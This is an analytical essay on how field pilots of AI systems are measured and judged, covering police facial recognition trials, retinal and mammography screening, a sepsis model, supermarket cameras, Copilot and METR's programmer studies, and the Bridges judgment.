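| Autumn rugby internationals | new | 0.57 | 91 | 13 (14%) |
| Six Nations rugby | new | mostly 0.59 | 48 | 22 (46%) |

The evaluators attribute the rise in precision from 3% to 46% to the new algorithm and to operators who knew the settings better. But precision had already risen from 3% to 61% between the first two events, both of which used the old algorithm. The second event had a higher threshold, a far smaller crowd, and a watchlist of 472 images instead of about 1,200. Precision then fell to 8% at the boxing match.

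Poor photographs caused many of the false alerts at the Champions League final. The watchlist included pictures from social media, surveillance and foreign police forces, and some showed people smiling, squinting or tilting their heads. Excluding the police officers, the 15 people matched most often accounted for more than a quarter of all alerts. Thirteen of them had photographs that were not taken in a custody suite.

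The force then restricted its watchlists to good custody photographs and started a programme to improve how staff took them. It had not planned for that cost. Another force that bought the same software without improving its photographs could not expect to match the later results.

Better photographs did not remove the problem entirely. At the rugby matches, one woman's watchlist image caused ten of the roughly 70 alerts that operators judged false, although Davies and colleagues saw nothing particularly wrong with the image. They suggest that some people have faces that are prone to false matches.

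The evaluators also tested recognition directly at the Wales v Italy match in March 2018. Seven volunteers put their photographs on the watchlist and made more than 90 walks past the cameras, varying their speed, direction and clothing. The software recognised them on 76% of the walks. It missed one volunteer half the time, and the watchlist had a photograph of him blinking and trying not to laugh. One man is too few to measure the effect of a bad photograph, but the result fits the pattern from the live events.

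Workload and light also affected the software, in ways that a trial in a quiet street at midday would not have revealed. The force first set the software to analyse up to 300 faces a second, but cut this to 50 because the laptops could not keep up. NEC later recommended 20. Even after the cut, a laptop became overloaded as the crowd left the Scotland match, and the software stopped detecting faces for 15 to 20 minutes. The new algorithm worked better than the old one at dusk, but neither worked after dark.

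The staff also changed. The force trained 38 operators for the Champions League final, but people who joined later got only brief instructions from a colleague. Fussey, Davies and Innes, in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, use the London and Welsh trials to argue that police discretion shapes what the technology can do. If they are right, a force that adopts another force's software cannot assume it will get the same results.

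### Eye screening in Thai clinics

In medicine, an older system also did well on stored data and then had problems in the field. Google's software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. It detected 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders. But the test used only images good enough to grade.

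*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of the system in 11 Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses at work. During the first six months, the nurses submitted 1,838 images, and the software rejected 393 (21%) as too poor to assess. Many clinics had no dedicated dark room, so patients' pupils stayed small and the pictures came out dim.

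Under the software's rules, patients with rejected images were told to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Nurses were frustrated when the software rejected an image that they could see showed a healthy eye. Slow internet connections also delayed screening, and one clinic that lost its connection for two hours screened about 100 patients instead of 200.

The 97% figure is consistent with these results because it described images of adequate quality, and the clinics produced fewer of those than the stored data had suggested. A pilot that reports accuracy should therefore also report how many cases the system rejected.

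Google and its Thai partners continued the work by running the system on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, and retina specialists checked its results (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022). The system found 91% of sight-threatening cases and correctly cleared 95% of the other patients. In October 2024, Google announced that partners in Thailand and India would provide six million free screenings over ten years.

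Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, later studied the software in routine use by having specialists regrade images from 4,537 patients at 45 Indian sites. The software detected about 97% of severe cases and correctly cleared about 96% of the other patients. It therefore performed at least as well in India as in Thailand, but the two studies defined serious disease differently, so the six-point difference in detection is not a precise measure of improvement.

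The Indian result is also an average over many clinics. The sample averaged about 100 patients per site. If one patient in 20 had severe disease, a typical site would contribute about five such cases, too few to show that the software was failing there.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

The sepsis model sold by Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, shows how far performance can vary between hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model calculates each patient's risk from data already in the record. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

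Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, including 2,552 in which sepsis developed. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model would have flagged 18% of all stays but only a third of those with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so doctors would have needed to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

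Part of the drop from Epic's figures came from the scoring method. The researchers used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, or over the whole stay if the patient never developed it. When they judged each prediction separately by whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.76. This is a reason to agree on the metric before comparing sites, but the choice of metric does not change how many patients with sepsis the alerts would have missed.

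The model also did poorly at some hospitals outside Michigan. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) tested it at nine hospitals in one American network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73. It generally did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and sicker patients. A pilot at the hospital with the highest AUC would not have shown that the model was barely better than chance at the hospital with the lowest.

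Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on doctors' antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Relying on antibiotic orders had been a weakness because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects infection. Local training should make the model fit each hospital better, but it also gives hospitals different versions of the model, so a good result at one is weaker evidence about another.

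### When the software changes after the trial

An update to an AI system can make a trial's results out of date even if nothing else changes. For example, the totals for the Metropolitan Police's ten test deployments combine alerts from two algorithms.

Fussey and Murray are inconsistent about when the algorithm changed. They write in one passage that the first three deployments used a different algorithm, and in another that the new one was introduced before the third deployment, which took place on Remembrance Sunday 2017. On both accounts, the six deployments they observed came after the change. The force then replaced its cameras between the Soho and Romford deployments. Identity checks confirmed two of the 14 alerts in Soho and six of the 26 in Romford, but those numbers are too small to show whether the new cameras helped.

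A new version of an algorithm can also change what a threshold means. When South Wales Police staff searched stored photographs with NEC's old algorithm, they usually set the minimum score below 0.55, because correct matches sometimes scored very low. With the new algorithm, they started at about 0.70.

Updates to facial recognition systems have often improved them. South Wales Police's new algorithm made only ten false matches among 44,468 faces at a music event in Swansea, according to Biometric Update's *New NEC algorithm dramatically improves accuracy of South Wales Police facial recognition*. But operators confirmed only two matches there, so five in six alerts were still wrong. An update can also improve average accuracy while making results worse for a small group, and an average from a new pilot might not reveal that.

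The most direct check is to run the old and new versions on the same input. South Wales Police did this informally at the boxing match, where one laptop ran the new algorithm on the same live camera feeds as the old one. The new version raised alerts that the old one did not. But staff moved the laptop between sites during the day, so nobody could make a systematic count.

Saved video, like the 2022 recordings, lets testers compare versions more carefully, because they can examine every walk on which the versions disagree. But they cannot use it to test a new camera or a new team of officers. The video also becomes less useful if a manufacturer can tune its software to it.

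Some organisations treat a new algorithm as a new product. The Home Office intends to use software from the French company Idemia in a new national facial matching service, and it commissioned a separate test of that software instead of relying on results for the existing system. The US Food and Drug Administration allows more flexibility for medical devices. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can describe its planned updates in advance, together with the tests each one must pass, and then release them without a new application.

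That approach works only if the user knows which version is running. A pilot report should therefore record the version number as well as the settings, and the contract should require the supplier to announce any change. Otherwise a hospital or police force may see its results shift and be unable to tell whether the cause was a change in the software or in local conditions, such as its patients or streets.

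### How many places, and how often?

Testing at several sites gives an estimate of how much performance varies between sites, which a single site cannot provide however many cases it contributes. It also makes the pilot more likely to include a site where the system fails. If the software works badly at one site in ten, five randomly chosen sites would have a 41% chance of including at least one such site. A 95% chance would require 29 sites.

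Organisations tend to pick pilot sites with willing staff and good equipment rather than choosing sites at random, which makes the results look better than they would elsewhere. A pilot would be more informative if it included a few sites that the organisation expects to be difficult, such as a badly lit street or a clinic with a slow connection.

Running a pilot at many sites reveals little about how they differ if the errors of interest are rare. Western Australia's police used their system at 43 locations in 2026 and counted nine incorrect alerts. At least 34 locations had none, so the counts cannot show which places have a high false alert rate. Seeded volunteers would allow a comparison of recognition across sites, because every walk produces a hit or a miss.

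Repeating a trial at the same site shows whether its result holds over time. If performance on one street falls between July and February with the same software, the location doesn't explain the drop, and the testers can look at changes in the light, clothing, cameras or staff. If they visit each site only once, they cannot separate the effects of these changes from the differences between sites.

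Neither design can cover a site unlike any the testers visited or a future version of the software. In those cases, a short local check before full use can catch the worst failures. Suppose a force sends 30 volunteers past the cameras once each and goes ahead only if the software recognises at least 22. Software that recognises 89% of people would fail this test less than once in 200 attempts, while software that recognises 50.7%, as in Chelmsford, would pass about once in 100. Detecting a smaller drop, from 89% to 83%, would take about 240 volunteers.

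## Does an accurate system achieve what it was adopted for?

A system can make almost no errors at any site and still achieve nothing for the organisation that bought it. British Transport Police, the force for Britain's railways, began a trial of live facial recognition at London stations in February 2026. The trial was meant to assess how well the technology worked in operation, how it affected public safety and whether it would suit the force in future. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by the end of September the force had spent about £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The system produced one false match, a rate of 0.0002%, and did not directly lead to any arrests.

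### Arrests near the cameras and arrests because of them

Officers at the stations arrested people during the deployments, but the force left these arrests out of the system's results because none came from a facial match. In a statement from August, quoted in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026), the force counted 13 arrests, for reasons including theft, public order offences and breaches of court orders. It also mentioned four arrests of people wanted by other forces, and it is unclear whether those four are among the 13.

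Police in Western Australia reported 122 arrests from their trial but did not specify how many followed from alerts, according to EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified*. All 122 could have, since the system raised 283 correct alerts, but the total may also include arrests that did not depend on the system. If British Transport Police had counted every arrest made during a deployment, they could have reported at least 13, even though their system had recognised nobody.

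The Metropolitan Police made nine arrests in their ten test deployments, eight of them after the watchlists grew. The longer lists probably helped, but the force also changed its algorithm and cameras during the trials and moved from one part of London to another. Nine arrests are too few to show how much each change contributed.

The match threshold, which British Transport Police stress they deliberately set high, can't be the main reason the station cameras found nobody. The Metropolitan Police use software from the same company at the same setting, 0.64, and their *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests from a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, where more than 470,000 people walked past cameras fixed to lampposts.

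The watchlist is a more likely explanation. By the rule of three, a system that raised no correct alerts could probably have been expected to raise no more than about three. At the 79% recognition rate Mansfield measured for this threshold, three correct alerts would mean about four people on the list walked past. Even if the station cameras recognised only half of those people, there were probably no more than about six among half a million passengers. British Transport Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026) limits the list to people the force already knows for offending on the railway, mostly those sought for serious offences or subject to court orders. People wanted only by other forces were not eligible, so the four people officers arrested anyway would not normally have been on it.

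Arrests per face scanned therefore depend heavily on whom a force chooses to look for. The Essex figures below come from the Guardian, as cited in Statewatch's *England*, an article on the spread of the technology.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 122, links to alerts unspecified | about 11,300 |
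| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | about 18,800 |
| London railway stations, February to September 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 from matches | no arrests |

A correct alert need not end in an arrest. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) covers four deployments in Manchester city centre in December 2025 at which officers confirmed 43 correct alerts. Of these, 13 led to an arrest, 23 had some other outcome, and seven led to no action. On the busiest day, 12 December, the cameras captured 40,766 faces, and 13 correct alerts led to one arrest.

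An alert that doesn't lead to an arrest isn't necessarily a failure. An officer who checks that a sex offender is keeping to a court order has done something useful without arresting anyone. But a police force that wants credit for such checks needs to record what they achieved, because the number of alerts cannot show it.

### What would have happened without the cameras

Some of the people arrested at a camera van would have been arrested the following week, at home or during a traffic stop, while others might have stayed free for years. The benefit of the system is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Researchers call what would have happened the counterfactual.

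Suppose police are looking for 1,000 people and would normally find 100 of them within three months. They start using facial recognition cameras and arrest 130 in the next three months, of whom 60 triggered an alert. The force can truthfully report 60 arrests from facial recognition, but it made only 30 more arrests than it would have without the cameras. Officers would have found the other 30 people anyway. Police cannot tell from an individual arrest record which group a person belonged to.

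The same problem affects claims about crime. The Metropolitan Police report that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, and that offences involving violence against women and girls fell by 21%. They mention no comparison area in the announcement. If crime in similar town centres without cameras fell by 8% over the same months, the pilot could account for at most about 2.5 percentage points of the overall fall.

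There are more specific reasons for caution. The force chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot. Places picked for an unusually bad year tend to improve the next year whatever anyone does, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The force had also already run successful deployments in Croydon, so the earlier period may have included facial recognition. And the cameras were on only during deployments, which came to about 100 hours (173 arrests at one every 35 minutes), or a little over 2% of the six months.

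Crime also fell at the railway stations during the police operations there. British Transport Police attribute this to wider policing and extra officers, which is surely right, as the software had not matched anybody. Signs about the cameras may have kept some offenders away. But the stations show that crime can fall during a facial recognition pilot without a single correct alert, and Croydon had extra officers on the street too.

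### Deciding beforehand what would count as success

British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) sets one numerical standard for performance, a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most scenarios. For the outcomes that matter to passengers, it asks staff to "monitor" crime in the areas covered, arrests and charges that result directly from alerts, and the number of repeat offenders caught. It does not specify how many arrests would justify the cost.

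The system's rate was about 500 times lower, so the trial passed its only numerical test by a wide margin. Big Brother Watch (2026) described the same result as a 100% failure rate. There is no agreed definition of success that could settle the disagreement.

The port trial at Holyhead had the same weakness. It had a target for false alerts, and its other key measure, according to Biometric Update, was recognition time. Neither measure depends on catching anyone. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) includes an 11-minute session in which the system raised one correct alert and officers intervened but made no arrest. Without a target for useful interventions, nobody can judge whether that was a good result.

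A police force that chooses its criterion for success after seeing the results can pick whichever measure looks best. It can emphasise how few false alerts there were if it made few arrests, the arrests if it made many, and reassurance or deterrence if it has neither result to report. A force could avoid this by publishing a rule before the pilot, such as "at least 20 arrests in six months of people who had been wanted for more than 30 days, or we stop". People could still dispute the numbers, but they would do so before anyone knew whether the system would meet them.

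A rule of this kind would also have settled what to do in August, when the planned six months had passed without a confirmed match. British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* announced an extension to November. There was a reasonable case for trying the cameras in a different kind of station, but a trial will tend to end when the results look good if its owner can extend it whenever they are disappointing.

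When Transport for London (2026), which runs the Underground, announced its part in the trial, it claimed that police use of the technology is "proven" to deter wanted criminals and reduce crime. In the same announcement, it promised to assess the technology's impact over the next four months. It also plans independent research on how safe people feel at the start and end of the programme. This research is better than counting alerts, but feelings of safety can change for many reasons between August and November. Asking the same questions at stations without cameras would show how much of any change was due to the trial.

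Under the railway force's own policy, an officer must consider before authorising a deployment whether less intrusive methods, such as ordinary policing, could achieve the same objective, and must refuse permission if they could do so effectively. The 13 arrests made without a match are relevant evidence because they came from patrols and engagement with the public. But nobody knows how many arrests the same officers would have made if they had not been staffing the cameras.

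### Supermarkets with and without cameras

A New Zealand trial came closer to measuring benefit. Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket group, used live facial recognition in 25 stores for six months in 2024 to spot people with a record of serious misconduct in its shops. The country's Privacy Commissioner had asked the company for evidence that the technology was a justified way to reduce retail crime, so the evaluation compared these stores with others that didn't use it. The evaluation estimated that facial recognition had reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%, the Commissioner reported in 2025.

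The system was not very accurate by the standards of the police trials. Staff confirmed 1,208 of its 1,742 alerts, or 69%, compared with 97% in Western Australia. But the supermarkets' result is better evidence of benefit, because it is an estimate of how much harm the cameras prevented. Western Australia's police have not published a comparable estimate, although their internal evaluation is due to cover operational effectiveness.

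Comparison stores remove the effect of anything that affects all stores alike, such as school holidays or a rise in the cost of living. The usual calculation subtracts the change in stores without cameras from the change in stores with them. If incidents fell by 20% in the stores with cameras and by 4% in the others, the estimated effect of the cameras would be a reduction of 16 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the cameras, which is doubtful if a company gives cameras to its most troubled stores, since those are the most likely to improve on their own. Choosing at random which stores get cameras makes the assumption much safer.

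Displacement is a harder problem. Suppose two neighbouring shops each have 100 incidents a month, and when one installs cameras, eight of its incidents move next door. The shop with cameras now has 92 incidents and its neighbour has 108, so the first looks about 15% safer although the total has not changed. An evaluator can check for this by looking separately at comparison stores near the cameras and far from them.

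The cameras scanned faces about 226 million times, counting repeat scans of the same shoppers, but the sample for judging the effect on crime was the 25 stores. A few stores with an unusually good or bad half-year could shift the estimate considerably. The 16% is therefore a reasonable central guess, but it is too imprecise for another retailer to expect the same figure.

### Minutes saved at a desk

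Organisations usually adopt AI in office work to save time, and the easiest way to measure the saving is to ask staff. The British government did this with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for programs such as Word and Outlook. About 20,000 civil servants used it in the last three months of 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to results the Government Digital Service published in June 2025. That is about 6% of a working day, or nearly two weeks a year.

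Those minutes are self-reported, and there was no comparison group of similar civil servants working without Copilot. People who like a new tool may overestimate how much time it saves them, and few people know how long a task would have taken without it. Some may also leave out the time they spend checking the tool's work.

The Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation over the same months, with 1,000 licences, and was more sceptical. Besides surveying users, its evaluators watched people do set tasks with and without the tool. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, though they saved very little time on emails. They made presentation slides about seven minutes faster but to a lower standard, and they analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately than people without it.

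The department found no robust evidence that time savings had led to higher productivity. It had collected little data on the question, so this is only weak evidence that there was no gain. But it did identify a step missing from the government's figure, since saving 26 minutes benefits the public only if the civil servant does something useful with the time.

A 2025 experiment by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, shows how wrong self-reports can be. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and models from the first half of 2025. Because each programmer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between programmers could not explain the result.

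Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

The error in the programmers' estimates was several times larger than the 6% gain that the civil servants reported, so a survey cannot establish a gain of that size. If METR had run an ordinary pilot and asked for feedback, it would have reported a 20% improvement. The civil servants may still have been right, since writing emails is not much like maintaining a large body of code.

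METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. The study had grown to 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For programmers who had taken part in the first study, AI appeared to cut the time by 18%, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. For new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include no effect, but the estimate for the returning programmers had changed from a slowdown to a speedup.

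The researchers thought the true gain was probably larger, because their comparison was becoming less reliable. Some programmers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half the work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the study measured its effect only on the others. Pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made programmers less willing to work without AI.

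So METR decided to change the design. An organisation that wants an unbiased comparison should run it early, before staff depend on the tool and refuse to work without it. But an early result may become outdated. The 19% slowdown was probably a fair measure of how those tools affected those programmers in early 2025. It would be a poor basis for a decision about the much stronger models available at the end of 2026.

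### Following women after a mammogram

The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden has the most thorough design in this group. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women who came for a mammogram between April 2021 and December 2022 to one of two ways of reading the images. In the standard method, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, software scored each examination for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

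The early results measured the software's effect on detection and workload. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the other group (5.0 per 1,000). The AI group also required 44% fewer readings, about 61,000 instead of 110,000. Many pilots would have ended at this point and been declared successful.

But finding more cancers does not necessarily help women, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment. To learn whether the additional detections mattered, the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. These cancers are often fast-growing, so if the software was finding dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

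| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not show a reduction. The researchers had designed it to rule out a rate more than 20% higher than with the standard method, not to show a reduction, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that criterion.

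Because the researchers chose the criterion in advance, it is clear what the trial established. With AI, radiologists did little more than half the reading, and women were not much worse off and may have been better off. A hospital short of radiologists could reasonably act on that. Had the researchers chosen the criterion afterwards, they could have presented the more attractive 12% figure as their main finding.

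The rise in the share of cancers found at screening, from 73.8% to 80.5%, also needs careful interpretation. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer in the interval before the next screening. Without AI, the other tumours might have been found at a later screening or might never have caused harm. Telling these cases apart will take further rounds of screening. The trial has not shown whether AI reduces deaths, the outcome patients care about most, and measuring that would take many more years and probably more women.

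### Are arrests of dangerous people benefit enough?

The police can reply that an arrest is a more direct benefit than a mark on a mammogram, and that it would be perverse to demand a controlled trial before arresting a suspected rapist. The people arrested in the Croydon pilot included some wanted for kidnap, rape and serious sexual assault. One woman had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years after failing to appear in court over an assault in 2004. The only false alert led to a brief conversation in the street, and the Metropolitan Police say that no false alert has ever led to an arrest.

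Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, also argues in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) that bans prevent anyone from gathering the data that good regulation needs. According to Gikay, if Parliament had banned the technology, as some campaigners wished, police forces could not have learned to use it safely or arrested over 900 wanted people in a single year.

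Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits* reports that Yeung and Li found no clear evidence in the London, Welsh, Berlin or Nice trials that facial recognition made police better at finding and arresting suspects, or of how much it helped. They say the police had the opportunity to gather this evidence and did not. The Cardiff evaluators could not quantify any effect on crime prevention, and claims about deterrence and public reassurance were also unproven. Because the cameras scan everybody, Yeung and Li want the evidence of benefit to meet an exceptionally high threshold. The Metropolitan Police replied that their early testing was limited, and that the system had led to more than 1,300 arrests since the start of 2024.

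The police's argument holds for some individuals. One woman had been missing for 20 years, so it is clear without a control group that ordinary methods had failed to find her. But the same announcement lists a man wanted for a rape that took place in November, during the pilot. Detectives were presumably already looking for him and might have found him within days. The total of 173 arrests includes both kinds of case. The force could separate them fairly easily by publishing how long each person had been wanted and what officers had already done to find them.

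Yeung and Li have the stronger case on the arrest totals. Gikay's argument supports running trials, but only trials designed to produce the needed evidence, and a count of arrests includes no comparison. The public also seems to want evidence of benefit. Jaffer describes a poll of Londoners, commissioned by a company that sells facial verification, in which 70% supported some police use but more than half wanted it only where there was a clear public benefit and strong safeguards.

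Police could run a better trial without leaving dangerous people off the watchlist. They could include everyone wanted for the most serious offences and choose at random which of the others to add. After three months, they would compare the share of people arrested, by any means, among those randomly added and those left off. If cameras raised that share from 10% to 13%, as in the earlier example, the trial would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Greater Manchester's longer watchlists had about 9,000 entries, so a large force could probably run such a trial.

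The government could also draw lots to decide which places get the cameras first. In January 2026, the Home Office said it would pay for 40 more camera vans, bringing the total to 50. By June it was still unknown which forces would receive them or when, according to Statewatch. Some areas will have to wait anyway, and if the order were random, the areas still waiting would be a fair comparison group for those that already had a van, at almost no extra cost. There would be too few areas to detect a small change in crime, but the government could at least learn whether the vans helped police find more of the people they were looking for.

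## Who should run and judge a pilot?

Someone has to count the results from the first areas to get the new camera vans and decide whether those results are good enough. The police hold the records and know the work, but they could lose equipment they want to keep if the results are poor. An outsider has less at stake but usually knows less about policing.

Even an outside evaluator's independence depends on who pays for the evaluation, chooses its question, holds the data, sets the pass mark (the result that will count as success), and decides whether and when to publish. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. For example, the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's test of the police software for searching stored photographs. Paying for the test does not seem to have changed the measurements, since the laboratory reported racial bias,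 but the government took 21 months to publish the findings.

### Researchers in the control room

Fussey and Murray were independent in most of these respects when they evaluated the London trials. Their funding came through a project of the Economic and Social Research Council, which distributes public research funds. They focused on how the police governed the trials, how officers used the system and whether the trials complied with human rights law. They sent the Metropolitan Police a draft so that the force could correct factual errors and reply to criticism, but it chose not to reply.

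The researchers depended on the police for their data. Officers let them into the control rooms, the briefings and several planning meetings. The researchers read every document the force gave them, but the force chose which ones to share. They thanked the officers for their openness, and they learned much of what they knew about how officers judged alerts by sitting beside them. A less cooperative force could have weakened the research by inviting them to fewer meetings.

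When the report came out in July 2019, Duncan Ball, a senior officer in the force, complained about its "negative and unbalanced tone" (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*). If the force had used its right of reply, readers could have compared its own error rate of 0.1% with the researchers' figures in one document.

Thompson also says the force "commissioned" the report, which is wrong about who paid for it. The mistake is understandable because, as Yeung and Li note, the London trials received funding on condition that independent academics evaluated them. Other funders could copy that condition, which obliges an organisation to accept outside scrutiny while the evaluators can still get their money from another source.

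Outsiders are particularly useful when an event can be interpreted in more than one way. In London, some people turned away to avoid the cameras. According to Yeung and Li, officers took this as evidence that the technology was disrupting crime, and sometimes as a reason to suspect the person. Officers at Stratford treated such people as suspicious even though their briefing had said that turning round was not suspicious in itself. A researcher would record the same people as having declined to take part. If the results had included the officers' interpretation, people who refused the test would have counted as evidence that it worked.

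### Free software at the Nice carnival

Nice gave outsiders a much smaller role in its trial. For three days in February 2019, the police ran facial recognition on six cameras at one entrance to the carnival, where staff were already checking bags at four gates. Confidentia, a cybersecurity company based in Monaco, supplied the AnyVision software for free so that the trial could test its accuracy. Nice has more public cameras than any other French city, so a good result there would have been valuable to a supplier.

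Volunteers acted out situations such as a lost child, a wanted person and an unauthorised visitor trying to get in. The city said it was testing the "relevance of such a tool" to citizens' well-being and safety, an aim so broad that almost no result could count as a failure. In its own report, the city judged the trial a success, and the mayor, Christian Estrosi, called for legislation to support future deployments.

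The trial's identity-check test had eight volunteers. Even if the software had verified all eight correctly, its true failure rate could plausibly have been as high as about 31%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Yeung and Li add that results from a controlled gate are weak evidence of how the software would perform where people walk freely.

In other ways, Nice did better than London. The volunteers had consented, other visitors could see signs about the test before they chose that entrance, and the city sent a data protection assessment to the French regulator, the CNIL, before the test. These steps did not make the evidence stronger, and having a university test the same eight people would not have done so either.

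### Opposite headlines about the same trials

A second evaluation of the London trials, which the Metropolitan Police commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, appeared in 2020. Yeung and Li compare it with the Essex report, in which Fussey and Murray criticised the police for a lack of transparency, poor engagement with local people and possible violations of privacy, and wanted live trials to stop until the force had dealt with their concerns. The laboratory emphasised the improvement in arrests and concluded that the technology was a valuable tool for law enforcement.

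The police paid for the favourable evaluation, which may have had some influence, but the two teams would probably have reached different conclusions even with identical funding because they asked different questions. The laboratory examined how well the system found wanted people and how the results changed as the force adjusted it. Fussey and Murray examined whether the police had a proper legal basis, had considered alternatives and had treated passers-by correctly. Both conclusions could be right, because a force can make more arrests at each deployment and still lack a legal basis for any of them.

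The trials had no comparison group, so neither team could estimate how many of the nine arrests depended on the cameras. The force decided to adopt the technology permanently in January 2020 without that estimate. Fussey and Murray, who began observing only at the fifth of the ten deployments, also found no clear research plan for the force's non-technical aims, such as learning whether the system was useful to policing. Even independent evaluators cannot recover an estimate that a trial was not designed to produce. They would be more useful if they joined earlier, when the organisation is writing down its question and its pass mark.

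The police should not have had to do that work alone. Fussey and Murray point out that the government had set no national standards for such trials, so police evaluation teams had to work out policy as well as do the scientific work. A force in that position will concentrate on what it knows how to measure, which in London was mostly the system's technical performance.

### The Bridges judgment

Under English law, a public body cannot leave checking for discrimination to its supplier. The rule comes from a case that Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, brought against South Wales Police with the support of the campaign group Liberty. Bridges had been near the force's facial recognition cameras in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition the following March. He was not on a watchlist, but he argued that the system had recorded his face anyway, and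 the force did not dispute this.

The High Court dismissed Bridges's claim in September 2019. *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020) reports that the Court of Appeal unanimously overturned that decision on 11 August 2020, on three of five grounds. The judges held that the rules gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on the list. They also held that the force's data protection assessment was deficient because it was based on the assumption that the system did not infringe the right to privacy, and that the force had not met its equality duty.

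The judges ruled against Bridges on proportionality, because the potential benefits of using the system were great and the effect on him was minor. A year earlier, Fussey and Murray had thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the London trials unlawful, because the legal basis was unclear and the police had not shown that the trials were necessary in a democratic society. The appeal judges accepted a similar objection about the legal basis, but they were less troubled by the interference with privacy.

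The equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to consider whether what they do could discriminate. The High Court had found no breach, because when the trial began in April 2017 there was no sign that the software might be biased. It also thought the force could properly keep the matter under review as the trial went on.

The argument on appeal mainly concerned what the force had known about NEC's software. Mr Roberts, a witness for the company, had said that the software's training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. Dr Jain, a computer scientist, replied that this was not enough to show that the software was unbiased. Jain could not test the claim because NEC would not release the details, citing commercial confidentiality.

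The Court of Appeal did not decide which of them was right. The judges objected that the force had never tried to find out, "either directly or by way of independent verification". They said NEC's secrecy might be understandable but did not enable the force to meet a duty it could not delegate. They also rejected the idea that a trial deserves more leeway and thought it, if anything, "all the more important" for an authority to gather the relevant information before or during one.

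The force therefore breached its duty by failing to check whether the software was biased. The judges noted that there was no clear evidence that it was, and the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Order* (2020) declares that the force did not comply with the duty. The judgment allows a force to check the software itself instead of using an outside evaluator, but the force cannot simply accept the manufacturer's word.

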